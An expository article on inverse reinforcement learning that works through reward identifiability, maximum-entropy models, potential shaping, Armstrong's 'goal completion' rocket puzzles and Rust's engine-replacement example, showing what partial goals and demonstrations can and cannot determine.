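# Inferring reward functions from partial goals and from demonstration trajectories

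## Trajectories, rewards and partial goals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that yields a high total reward. IRL infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists had studied a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

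The method is attractive when people can do a task but cannot easily specify it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as its example, since few drivers could write down exactly how they weigh competing considerations. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team working with Google Maps data fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

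However, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Often the person can also state a partial goal, which describes some of the reward directly and leaves the rest unstated. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls it "goal completion" when an agent is given a partial goal and infers the missing parts from human behaviour. How much a partial goal adds depends on which parts of the reward the behaviour left undetermined.

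### A driver with two roads

A driver goes from home to the office each morning by one of two routes. The bridge takes 20 minutes and costs 3 dollars in tolls. The road through the old town takes 30 minutes and is free. A passenger keeps a log of the trips and wants to know how much the driver minds each minute of driving and each dollar spent.

Researchers describe such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor β between 0 and 1. Here the states are places on the map and the actions are turns. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there.

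A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions, such as one morning's drive. The log contains trajectories and no rewards. The driver is supposed to want a policy that makes the expected discounted total large:

E[ R(s₀,a₀) + β R(s₁,a₁) + β² R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

With β = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Q(s,a) denotes the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards.

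Much of IRL assumes a linear reward, R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), because giving each state-action pair its own unknown reward would create a great many unknowns. The vector φ lists features, which are measured properties of a state or action, and w contains a weight for each feature. In the driver example, the features are minutes and dollars, with weights −m and −t, so m is the penalty per minute and t is the penalty per dollar of tolls. For simplicity, we treat the choice of road as a single action with its whole penalty applied at once. Both roads end at the office, so future rewards are the same, and the bridge is better by 10m − 3t.

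### From behaviour back to reward

An IRL algorithm needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model. The simplest one is that the demonstrator acts optimally. For that case Ng and Russell characterised every reward function that fits. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem, with R a list of rewards for the states, a policy π is optimal exactly when

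(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The matrix P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a holds those for taking action a in every state. The product (I − βP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore requires that no departure from the policy, in any state, would increase long-run value.

These are linear inequalities, and they usually define a region of reward functions rather than a single one. If the driver takes the bridge every day, the passenger learns only that 10m ≥ 3t. If m = 1, t can be anything up to 3.33, including a negative number, which would mean the driver likes paying tolls. To choose within the region, Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the observed actions beat their nearest rivals by a wide margin. The driver's behaviour gives no evidence for the reward this rule selects over the others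 in the region.

Abbeel and Ng found a way to copy the driver without determining which reward function the driver has. If μ(π) is the expected discounted sum of features under a policy π, then a linear reward with weights w gives an expected total of w·μ(π). Their method, feature matching, looks for a policy with the same μ as the demonstrator's, which therefore earns the same expected total whatever w is. If the driver takes the bridge on 73 per cent of mornings, and so averages about 22.7 minutes and 2.19 dollars, a learner that takes it equally often does exactly as well under the driver's reward function without having to identify w.

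A driver who mixes the two roads also makes trouble for the assumption of optimality, because an optimal driver would do so only if the roads were exactly tied. The maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in 2008, allows for variation. Among all policies that match the demonstrator's feature totals, it selects the most random one, on the principle that the learner should assume no more structure than the data require. The resulting choice rule is

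π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ),

where the sum runs over the available actions a′ and σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 1, an action whose Q is higher by one unit is 2.7 times as likely, and one higher by two units is 7.4 times as likely. The Q in this formula takes the noise into account: Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + β E[V(s′)], where V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). To fit the weights, an algorithm compares the demonstrator's feature totals with those that the current weights predict. If the prediction has the driver paying more in tolls than the log shows, the algorithm lowers the weight on tolls and tries again.

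Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. They assume the driver always picks the better road, but for reasons the observer can only partly see, such as a traffic report on the radio. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts predict the same trajectories if their conventions for the noise match, so observers could not use a log of states and actions to tell them apart.

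### Why several rewards fit the same trajectories

Under the maximum-entropy model with σ = 1, a 73 per cent share for the bridge means that 10m − 3t = 1, which is one equation with two unknowns, the value of a minute (m) and the value of a dollar (t). A driver who values a minute at 0.2 and a dollar at 0.33 fits this equation, and so does one who values a minute at 0.4 and a dollar at 1. If the toll rose to 5 dollars, the first driver would take the bridge on 58 per cent of mornings and the second on 27 per cent.

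Whether this matters depends on what the learner is for. Skalse and Abate point out that false preferences are good enough for a learner that only imitates, as long as they help it imitate, but not for someone who wants to know the demonstrator's actual aims. A learner that must choose roads under the new toll also needs to know those aims.

Constant rewards also cause ambiguity, in addition to the lack of variety in the driver's choices. If we assume the driver acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any log, because every action is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. Amin and Singh note that no number of experiments removes this ambiguity. The maximum-entropy model does better because it predicts that an indifferent driver would split the mornings evenly at this fork, so a long log with 73 per cent on the bridge is evidence against indifference.

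Rescaling rewards is mostly harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They liken the change of scale to counting in cents instead of dollars. In the maximum-entropy model, multiplying the rewards and the noise σ by the same factor leaves the choices unchanged. Kang fixes the noise at 1, which sets the unit of reward.

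Potential shaping does more damage. Ng and colleagues described it in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, which they call a potential, and change the reward to

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

If the commute has two legs and Φ is 5 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere, the altered reward adds 5β for turning towards the bridge and subtracts 5 on leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so its discounted value from home is also 5β, and the two cancel. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state and not on the roads chosen. Kang shows that the maximum-entropy policy also stays exactly the same, so even richer data from that policy cannot distinguish the two rewards. (Kang writes the formula with the sign of Φ reversed, which describes the same family, since Φ can be any function.) In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement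 Learning*, Cao and colleagues (2021) show that one free number per state remains, because with n states and k actions the reward has nk unknown values and the policy supplies only n(k − 1) numbers.

The cancellation depends on the road map. Suppose the city reroutes the left turn so that it leads to a tunnel. A learner that stores R′ as a table of states and actions still credits the left turn with 5β, but no later charge cancels it. Rawat and Rust give an even simpler example, the reward log π(a|s), which scores each action by how often the driver takes it. For our driver, that is −0.31 for the bridge and −1.31 for the old town. This reward reproduces the logged choices perfectly and belongs to the same family as the true reward. But it has no terms for minutes or dollars, so it would still predict that the driver takes the bridge 73 per cent of the time, however the toll changed.

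Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show when two reward functions give every possible trajectory the same total reward, up to one common factor. The functions may differ by rescaling, by shaping with a potential that is zero at the start, and by any change to transitions the agent can never reach. So even the exact total for every possible trajectory would not determine the reward for each transition, and would give no information about unreachable ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that for maximum-entropy demonstrators, apart from shaping, the reward can vary freely on whatever has zero probability under the demonstrator's policy.

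### What a longer log can settle

Some of this is due to a shortage of data. After ten mornings the passenger's estimate of 10m − 3t is 1 give or take 0.7, which hardly rules out a driver with no preference between the roads. After a thousand mornings it is 1 give or take 0.07. A longer log also records rarer choices. Amin and Singh distinguish a learner that sees the whole policy from one that sees only trajectories, and so knows the policy only in the states they pass through. The maximum-entropy model gives every available turn some probability, so a long enough log will contain even a side street that the driver takes one morning in a thousand. An optimal driver would never take that street, and the learner could infer only that its reward is too low for the driver to choose it.

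Observing a thousand more mornings, however, would not separate m from t. We would know the value of 10m − 3t more exactly, but every pair of costs that gives that value would still fit equally well. More observations would not resolve the ambiguity from shaping or from unreachable roads either. Amin and Singh use the term "experimental unidentifiability" for ambiguity that remains in one environment but could be removed by observing another. The two costs are an example, because changing the toll would separate them. A statement from the driver could also separate them, without any change to the road.

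### What a partial goal leaves open

Partial goals come in several forms, and they leave different things for the trajectories to supply.

| What the learner receives | For the driver | What it still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the weights | A minute costs 0.2 | The other weights, here the cost of a dollar |
| An end state | Be at the office | What counts on the way there |
| A task reward without the prohibitions | Save minutes | Which roads or manoeuvres the driver rules out, however much time they save |
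| Examples of success | Photographs of the car parked at work | What makes those scenes successes, and how to bring one about |
| An instruction in words | "Get me to work before nine" | What the words refer to here, and the wishes the speaker left out |
| A formal task description | A logical formula: reach the office, and never enter the bridge on a red light | How the driver ranks the trips that satisfy the formula |

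Partial goals are easiest to follow when some weights are known. If m is 0.2, the equation becomes 2 − 3t = 1. This gives a weight of about 0.33 on each dollar and removes the ambiguity. Econometricians usually specify the payoff of one action in every state instead, which supplies one number per state, as many as shaping leaves free. The choice of features also restricts the possible rewards. A passenger who assumes that only minutes and tolls count has excluded the 5-point bonus at the bridge, since no pair of weights produces it.

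Other true statements may not resolve the uncertainty that matters. The passenger learns nothing about the driver's attitude to tolls from knowing that the driver wants to be at the office, because both roads lead there. That knowledge would help if the passenger were instead unsure about the destination, such as whether the driver was really heading for the bakery next door.

A known task reward can make a very short log informative. Suppose the passenger knows that each minute of travel reduces the reward by 0.2, and sees a free street past a school that would save five minutes over the only alternative, which is also free. A driver with no objection to that street would take it on 73 per cent of mornings, and would avoid it ten mornings in a row with a probability of about two in a million. A prohibition is the natural explanation. If the passenger didn't know the penalty per minute, they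 could not calculate this probability, and the driver might simply not be in a hurry.

All of this assumes that the driver's statement is true. Suppose the driver gives the penalty for a minute as 0.2 when it is really 0.4. The passenger then infers a penalty of 0.33 for a dollar when it is really 1, and the two wrong values still reproduce the log perfectly. Rawat and Rust likewise warn that if the payoff econometricians treat as known is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong despite the perfect fit, and predictions for new conditions may fail. In this example, the passenger would expect the driver to take the bridge on 58 per cent of mornings after the toll went up, but the driver would take it on 27 per cent.

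## A rocket told only part of its goal

Armstrong introduced goal completion in January 2016 in two posts on the forum LessWrong, *Goal completion: the rocket equations* and, five days later, *Goal completion: algorithm ideas*. He was worried about agents that pursue a stated goal at the expense of whatever people forgot to state, such as a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible but not to keep its passengers alive. A reader commented that any non-trivial goal given to an AI leaves some omissions to be filled in. Armstrong more or less agreed and replied that he was trying to automate the process. Neither post reports any experiments.

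Armstrong's example is a rocket that has to dock at a space station by reaching it with a velocity of zero. The rocket travels along a line of squares. On each turn it moves by its current velocity and then changes that velocity by an acceleration of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3. Armstrong tells the agent that docking is the end state and that every turn before it carries a penalty of 1. He does not tell it that an acceleration of ±2 is uncomfortable for the passenger and carries a penalty of 10, or that ±3 kills the passenger and carries a penalty of 1,000. The agent has an exact model of how the rocket moves and records of human pilots who fly perfectly, and it has to infer the rest of the reward from these.

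### What one flight shows

In the second post, the rocket starts at rest, 36 squares from the station. The pilot accelerates by 1 for six turns, which covers 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 squares, and then brakes by 1 for six turns, which covers the remaining 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21. Under Armstrong's rules this takes 12 turns, although he writes 13 at this point. With accelerations of ±2 the rocket could dock in 9 turns, and with ±3 in 7.

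If time were all that mattered, the pilot would have taken 7 turns. Since the pilot is perfect and the reward function penalizes time, it must also penalize something about hard acceleration. The agent can calculate a lower bound on that penalty from how much time the pilot could have saved by using ±2 a few times.

| Uses of ±2 | Fewest turns to dock | Turns saved | Turns saved per use |
|---|---|---|---|
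| 0 | 12 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 3/5 |

Three uses of ±2 save the most turns per use. The rocket can run through speeds of 2, 4, 5, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and come to rest at the station on the tenth turn. If the penalty for each use were less than two-thirds of a turn, the three penalties together would be less than the two turns saved, and a perfect pilot would have flown that way. The penalty for ±2 is therefore at least 2/3. By the same reasoning, the penalty for ±3 is at least 1.5, because two uses, one at each end of the flight, bring the total down to 9 turns. These calculations ignore discounting.

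The true penalties are 10 and 1,000. The passenger could derive an equation from the driver's mix of two roads, but a perfect pilot's flight gives only inequalities. Every penalty above the lower bound produces exactly the same flight.

Other flights can raise the lower bound on the penalty, but no flight that starts at rest can raise it above 1, however long the trip. From 35 squares away, the pilot still needs 12 turns with accelerations of ±1, and a single use of ±2 would cut that to 11, so a 12-turn flight shows that the penalty is at least 1. Armstrong's proof in the first post explains the limit. Replacing each +2 in a flight with two turns of +1, and each −2 with two turns of −1, adds one turn per replacement and takes the rocket at least as far. A flight that uses only ±1 can therefore cover the original distance in no more turns than that, so each use of ±2 saves at most one turn.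 Pilots with penalties of 1.1 and 10 would fly every trip from rest in the same way.

The pilot's choices reveal more about the penalty when the rocket starts out moving. Suppose the rocket is 10 squares from the station and approaching at 5 squares a turn. If it brakes by 1, it overshoots and has to come back, which takes 10 turns in all. Using −2 once at the start would reduce the total to 6 turns. A pilot who refuses to do so must put the penalty at 4 or more.

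### What the statement adds

Armstrong calls goal completion "trivial" when the agent knows all the features. The agent runs an ordinary IRL algorithm (he uses Abbeel and Ng's) and considers only rewards that agree with the partial goal. He sees two advantages over using trajectories alone. A partial goal may be very informative when there are few trajectories, and it can help the agent choose among several rewards that fit the same trajectories, which matters once the agent leaves its training environment.

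The 36-square flight supports the first claim. From one flight of 12 turns, the agent can infer numerical lower bounds for two penalties, but only because it was told that each turn lowers the reward by 1. Without that information, it couldn't rule out that the pilot was simply in no hurry, like the driver who avoided the street past the school. The information also provides a unit for the penalties.

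The second claim depends on which part of the goal people state. Knowing the penalty for a turn doesn't determine whether the penalty for discomfort is 1 or 10, or whether ±2 is worse than ±3. The pilot uses neither ±2 nor ±3, so the flight sets a separate lower bound on each penalty but doesn't constrain their ratio. A reward with a penalty of 10 for discomfort and 1.6 for death fits the flight perfectly. In an emergency that required hard braking, an agent that adopted this reward would choose to kill the passenger rather than cause discomfort.

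Armstrong's remedy is to tell the agent the trade-offs that people have quantified. Actuaries may have worked out how injury or discomfort compares with death, which would give the agent the ratio it cannot get from the pilot. If it learned that ±3 is 100 times as bad as ±2, then knowing that the penalty for ±2 is at least 2/3 would tell it that the penalty for ±3 is at least about 67. He also suggests telling an agent the price a society has set on a life, $5.8 million in his example, so that it treats small inconsistencies in people's behaviour as noise.

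### Death, discomfort and a pair of dice

In a slightly different puzzle from the first post, the agent's description of the state includes whether the passenger is alive and whether a pair of dice is still attached to the rocket's windshield, but it has no variable for discomfort. The dice fly off if the rocket overshoots the station. In every recorded flight, the passenger lives and the dice stay on. Armstrong asks whether the agent can tell that the passenger's survival matters enormously and the dice don't matter at all.

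He informally describes the inference he expects. Accelerations of ±3 would best serve the stated goal, yet the pilots avoid them. Those accelerations switch the passenger from alive to dead, so there is probably a penalty for reaching that state. The pilots also avoid ±2, which does not change the passenger's state, so the penalty must be on the acceleration itself.

This works for the passenger because the stated goal gives the pilots a reason to use ±3 and they decline. In this version the penalty for death is 1,000, applied once however many times the rocket then accelerates by 3, so a pilot who takes 12 turns over 36 squares when 7 were possible shows that avoiding a death is worth at least five turns. There is no comparable evidence about the dice. The fastest flight from rest does not overshoot, so pilots would keep their dice whether or not they valued them. The agent can conclude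 that death is bad, but not that the dice are unimportant. It also cannot tell whether the penalty for ±3 belongs to the death or to the acceleration, because the two always occur together. An agent that assigned the penalty to the acceleration would not object to killing the passenger by some other means.

Even the full reward does not quite match what Armstrong intended. The penalty of 1,000 for a death applies only once, so on a long enough journey the agent does better by letting the passenger die. That happens at about 1.4 million squares, where flying at ±3 throughout saves 1,000 turns. Armstrong points out this flaw himself and keeps the station within 250,000 squares. A commenter proposed a penalty of 1,000 for every turn on which the passenger is dead. Armstrong objected that after an accidental death the agent would then be penalised forever. The commenter suggested ending the penalty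 when the rocket docks. He or she also warned against the similar scheme of rewarding the agent with 1,000 for each turn on which the passenger is alive and the rocket has not yet arrived, because the rocket would then never arrive.

### When the agent lacks the right feature

In the harder half of the second post, the agent can no longer represent a dislike of hard acceleration. Armstrong removes ±3 for simplicity and gives the agent two features. One is 1 whenever the rocket is docked, and the other is 1 on every turn. Their weights are in the ratio 1 to −1, so the reward for a turn is −1 before docking and 0 afterwards. The agent has no feature for ±2, so it has no weight to adjust.

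Feature matching goes wrong here in an instructive way. The every-turn feature has the same total under all policies, so only the docking feature can distinguish them. If the rocket docks after T turns and stays there, that feature's discounted total is

βᵀ + βᵀ⁺¹ + βᵀ⁺² + … = βᵀ/(1 − β).

The pilot docks after 12 turns, for a total of β¹²/(1 − β), while the agent's best policy for the stated reward docks after 9 turns, for a total of β⁹/(1 − β). No pair of weights on these two features makes it optimal to dock after 12 turns, because the rocket should dock sooner if docking is good and stay away if docking is bad.

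Armstrong then loosens the partial goal and lets the agent consider the opposite reward, under which docking is bad. The best policy for that reward is to accelerate at random and never dock, which has a docking total of zero. Now the agent can match the pilot by mixing the two. At the start of each voyage it commits itself to the 9-turn flight with probability β³, and otherwise to never docking. On average its docking total is β³ × β⁹/(1 − β), which equals the pilot's. (Armstrong's exponents are 13 and 10, one too high in each case, so his mixing probability of β³ is still right.)

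With β = 0.95, this agent docks after 9 turns on about six voyages in seven and drifts forever on the other. It imitates the pilot perfectly on the known features. But the 9-turn flight uses ±2 eight times, so its true penalty without discounting is 89, compared with 12 for the pilot's flight. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that equal feature totals earn equal rewards whatever the weights, but only if the reward is built from the listed features.

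More data would not help an agent that lacks the right feature. Armstrong imagines a "cosmic wind" that gives the rocket a random position and velocity on the first turn, so that the agent sees what the pilot does in many situations. The agent still averages the pilot's docking totals over all the starts and finds another mixture of fast docking and never docking that matches them. If the agent had the feature, the random starts would narrow down the feature's weight, as the moving rocket above did.

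### Searching for the missing feature

The agent therefore has to guess a new feature, which it can do by comparing the pilot with the mixed policy. The two look identical on the known features but behave very differently, so a good candidate is a feature that accounts for the difference.

The danger is that an agent with enough features can match the pilot's flight without learning what to do elsewhere. This version of the rocket world has 10,000 states and five accelerations, so there are 50,000 combinations of the two. An agent with a separate feature for each combination could reproduce the pilot's flight exactly by penalising every departure from it. But the pilot visited only 12 states on the way to the station, and this reward would give no guidance in the others. If the rocket started at rest 35 squares away, a state the pilot never passed through, the agent would have no reason not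 to accelerate by 2.

Armstrong concludes that the agent needs some structure on the candidates before it looks at the data, such as a list of features to try, a prior probability for each, or the output of a neural network. The agent ranks the candidates by how likely they are and by how well they separate the pilot's actions from the mixture's. It adds the highest-ranked one, recomputes the optimal policy, and repeats until its behaviour is close to the pilot's.

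The same accelerations are available in every state of the rocket world, so it is natural for the agent to look first at features that depend only on the acceleration. The pilot generally chooses ±1, whereas the 9-turn flight mostly uses ±2. Three simple features would capture this difference: one for ±2, one for +2 alone and one for −2 alone. If the agent picks the first, it finishes in one step. If it picks +2 alone (plus means towards the station), it stops accelerating hard but still brakes hard, and docks in 11 turns, one fewer than the pilot. The remaining discrepancy leads it to add −2. It then behaves correctly, with two penalties where the true reward has one.

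The procedure depends on a good list of candidate features. Acceleration features are easy to think of when every action is just an acceleration. In the example of driving to the airport, the omitted considerations include traffic rules and the survival of everyone on the road, and Armstrong does not explain in the post how a short list would come to include them. He suggests that the agent could show people a candidate feature before adopting it, which might raise issues they had not considered. He also treats it as a warning sign if the weights can vary a great deal without changing the behaviour, because this means there are too many features for the information in the partial goal and the trajectories. By that test, the agent should ask questions even in the easy version, where the penalty for ±2 can be anything from 2/3 upwards.

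### Bad examples and urgent ones

People also teach by pointing out what not to do. What this adds is not obvious, because every good trajectory already implies many bad ones. A pilot who chooses among seven accelerations on each of 12 turns rejects 72 alternatives. Armstrong starts from the mistakes that people mention. Nobody warns a learner against driving at 79.99 km/h instead of 80, or against crashing into the White House and trying to start a nuclear war. He proposes that a negative example is an action that someone is likely to choose and that is unusually harmful among the likely ones.

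The agent can then look for a feature that separates the pilot's actions from both the mixture's actions and the ones people have warned against. If it learns just as quickly without the warnings and still avoids those actions, it was already classifying the flagged cases correctly. Armstrong would have it remember the warnings anyway, since people may have meant them for situations outside the training environment.

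He thinks "extreme examples" may be at least as useful. These are good decisions made under unusual pressure, such as when the rocket is carrying urgently needed medical supplies. To put numbers on his example, suppose each turn of delay now carries a penalty of 25. By the table above, five uses of ±2 save three turns, which avoids a penalty of 75 but adds one of 50. No other plan does better, so the pilot docks in 9 turns.

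The agent learns more from this one flight than from any number of ordinary ones. The pilot could have stopped at three uses of ±2 and docked in 10 turns, so the last two uses were worth it to save 25. The penalty for each is therefore at most 12.5, which is the first upper limit on the discomfort penalty. The pilot could also have docked in 9 turns with two uses of ±3 but preferred five of ±2, so an acceleration of 3 must be at least two and a half times as bad as an acceleration of 2. The flight also rules out the reward function in which death has a smaller penalty than discomfort.

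However, the agent has to know about the urgency. If it still believed that each turn reduced the reward by 1, the same flight would imply a penalty of at most 1/2, which contradicts the minimum of 2/3 from the ordinary flight. So an extreme example needs its own partial goal, and the wrong one makes the pilot look incompetent.

### Objections from readers

The most basic criticism was that goal completion is not meaningfully different from IRL. One commenter argued that existing algorithms already solve the problem in principle and that the hint adds little information. The commenter thought it would be more natural to treat what people say as evidence about their goals, just like what they do. The agent could learn how statements relate to goals, or assume that the speaker chooses words with the agent's interpretation in mind. (The lava and vase examples below take this approach.) Armstrong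 agreed that this would be right for an agent with extreme computing power, but said he wanted to see whether less powerful agents could learn anything with his method. The commenter replied that Armstrong should then take the algorithms he expected to fail and show that his change improved them in practice.

Neither post does that, and for the hint Armstrong actually gives, the calculation mostly supports the commenter. Knowing that a turn has a penalty of 1 sets the unit and rules out pilots who do not care about arriving, and the flight supplies the remaining information. But the criticism does not apply to every hint. No number of ordinary flights reveals the ratio of discomfort to death, so a single sentence from an actuary is more informative about that ratio than the whole flight record.

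Another reader pointed out that the agent can learn nothing from the hint unless it has some prior expectation about what has been left out. Without one, the unstated part of the reward could include +2 for every turn, which would change the stated penalty of 1 into a gain of 1. This objection applies to the floors calculated above, which assume that the only unstated terms are penalties for hard acceleration. If the unstated part also included a bonus of 0.5 for each turn in flight, the net penalty per turn would be 0.5, and the floor for ±2 would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. The reader suggested that the agent should expect the stated reward to be roughly right in the situations people had in mind when they stated it. Armstrong agreed and said he hoped to build up to this in the model.

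Several readers worried about the assumption that pilots are perfect. Suppose the pilots spend ten turns going through a paper checklist before they move. An agent that could do all the checks in one turn might still sit there for ten, which one reader called artificial superstition. The stated goal makes this worse in one respect, because the agent can calculate that sitting still must be worth at least the nine turns it wastes. Armstrong replied that the next step was to tell noise from performance. He conceded that the problem was big, but thought that an agent that mistook some human biases for values would waste a lot of effort without necessarily doing anything terrible. Another commenter thought that error and bias were the central problem and objected to his calling them a subtlety.

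The most constructive suggestion came from a commenter who knew linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of limits. Each limit has a "shadow price", the amount by which the best total would improve if the limit were relaxed by one unit. Keeping the dice has a shadow price of zero because it does not affect the plan. No penalty for losing them, however large, would change the flight. The limit on acceleration does affect the plan, and its shadow price corresponds roughly to the floors calculated above. Armstrong had not met the idea and asked to hear more. The commenter proposed that the agent report these prices to people and ask whether each limit was real or the experts had lacked imagination. For the 36-square flight, it would report an unstated penalty of at least two-thirds of a turn for accelerating by 2. For the checklist, it would report that the pilots seem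 to value sitting still at nine turns or more, and someone could correct it.

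## Engine replacement: one known payoff identifies the rest

In the rocket example, Armstrong's hint left a wide range of possible penalties, and observing ordinary flights from rest could not narrow it. Economists use a more informative partial goal, which specifies the whole reward of one action in every state. If the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy choice rule, this provably determines all the other rewards.

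The classic application is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. He had to decide when to replace a bus's engine. A new engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to run and may break down. Rust had records of mileages and replacements, and he wanted to infer the costs Zurcher was weighing.

A table of how often Zurcher replaced engines at each mileage would not show what he would do if the buses started driving fewer miles, because his decision rule would change too. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to economic forecasting in 1976. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and colleagues cite it as a reason to look for the actual rewards behind behaviour, not just rewards that reproduce it.

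### What the choices determine

With the noise σ set to 1, the maximum-entropy rule can be written as log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the total value of being in state s. Since Q(s,a) is R(s,a) + β E[V(s′)], rearranging gives

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′)].

A long enough log gives us the choice probabilities π and the transition probabilities in the expectation. We also assume the discount factor β is known, so the only unknowns on the right-hand side are the values V(s), one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that these values can be any numbers. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy.

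Now suppose that two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy, with values V₁ and V₂. If we subtract one equation from the other, the term log π(a|s) cancels. Writing Φ for V₂ − V₁, we get

R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a) = β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

which is the formula for potential shaping. Shaping also leaves the maximum-entropy policy unchanged, as we saw with the driver. So two reward functions give the same maximum-entropy policy in an environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for the economists' model in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who stated it for maximum-entropy IRL.

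We therefore need one more piece of information per state to determine the full reward. A known payoff can provide it, and a second log from a sufficiently different environment often can too.

### Why one known payoff is enough

Suppose we know the reward g(s) for replacing the engine in each state s. Econometricians call replacement the anchor action. Here is Kang's proof, slightly shortened.

Apply the equation for R(s,a) to the anchor action and solve for V(s):

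V(s) = g(s) − log π(replace|s) + β E[V(s′) | s, replace].

This gives one linear equation for each state, and V is the only unknown. The term −log π(replace|s) is large in states where the owner rarely replaces the engine and so must have a better option.

These equations have only one solution. If there were two, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = β E[D(s′) | s, replace] in every state. The right-hand side is β times an average of values of D, so its absolute value is at most β times the largest absolute value of D. The largest absolute value of D is therefore at most β times itself, and since β is less than 1, it must be zero.

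Once we know V, the equation for R(s,a) gives the reward of every other action in every state, which completes the proof.

The theorem relies on the demonstrator's variability. If an owner always kept low-mileage engines and always replaced high-mileage ones, we would have only inequalities even with a known payoff for replacing, as with the perfect rocket pilot. The log must also contain the anchor action in every state. If a short log has no replacements at low mileage, we can't estimate log π(replace|low).

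An anchor also deals with a reader's objection to Armstrong's proposal, that the unstated part of the reward might include a bonus for every turn. This was possible because the hint gave only part of the reward for each action. An anchor gives the whole reward for one action, so that action can't have an unstated bonus.

### An engine with two mileages

Let the engine have either low or high mileage. In the next period, it has high mileage if the owner keeps it and low mileage if the owner replaces it. The discount factor is 0.9. In the log, the owner replaces the engine with probability 0.1 at low mileage and 0.5 at high mileage.

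Take the reward for replacing to be 0 at both mileages. The anchor equations are

V(low) = 0.9 V(low) − log 0.1, so V(low) = 23.03

V(high) = 0.9 × 23.03 − log 0.5 = 21.42.

The rewards for keeping the engine follow:

R(low, keep) = log 0.9 + 23.03 − 0.9 × 21.42 = 3.65

R(high, keep) = log 0.5 + 21.42 − 0.9 × 21.42 = 1.45.

At high mileage, the owner is equally likely to keep or replace the engine, even though keeping it has the higher immediate reward. Replacing it makes up the difference by providing a low-mileage engine in the next period, an advantage with a discounted value of 0.9 × (23.03 − 21.42), or 1.45. From the log, we can infer only that the two choices have equal total rewards. We need the anchor to divide those totals into immediate and future rewards.

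We can set the reward for replacing the engine to 0 without knowing the engine's price, although Kang describes that cost as part of the model's specification. If a replacement costs the same at every mileage, adding that cost to every reward makes replacing worth 0 everywhere and doesn't change the owner's behaviour. The partial goal is therefore the claim that the replacement cost does not depend on mileage. The inferred reward for keeping the engine then includes the price, because it is the difference between the rewards for keeping and replacing.

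### When the known payoff is wrong

Suppose an analyst believes that a worn engine takes extra labour to remove, and so sets the reward for replacing it at −5 at high mileage and 0 at low mileage, when the true reward is 0 at both. The same calculation then gives different rewards for keeping the engine.

| | Replacing is worth 0 at both mileages (true) | Replacing is worth −5 at high mileage (false) |
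|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping, low mileage | 3.65 | 8.15 |
| Reward for keeping, high mileage | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| Replacement in the log, low mileage | 10% | 10% |
| Replacement in the log, high mileage | 50% | 50% |
| Replacement if mileage stops rising, low mileage | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| Replacement if mileage stops rising, high mileage | 85% | 99.7% |

Both columns fit the log perfectly. The false rewards are the true ones shaped with a potential of 5 at high mileage and 0 at low mileage. Shaping adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for keeping a low-mileage engine, because that leads to high mileage, and subtracts 5 from the reward for either action at high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine also gains the 4.5, so its reward falls by only 0.5. These changes cancel as long as keeping an engine always leads to high mileage.

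Now suppose that mileage stops rising when the owner keeps the engine. At low mileage, both actions then lead to low mileage in the next period, so only the immediate rewards matter. The true rewards predict replacement with probability 1/(1 + e^3.65), about 2.5 per cent. The false rewards predict 1/(1 + e^8.15), about 0.03 per cent, because the bonus of 4.5 remains but the later charge no longer applies.

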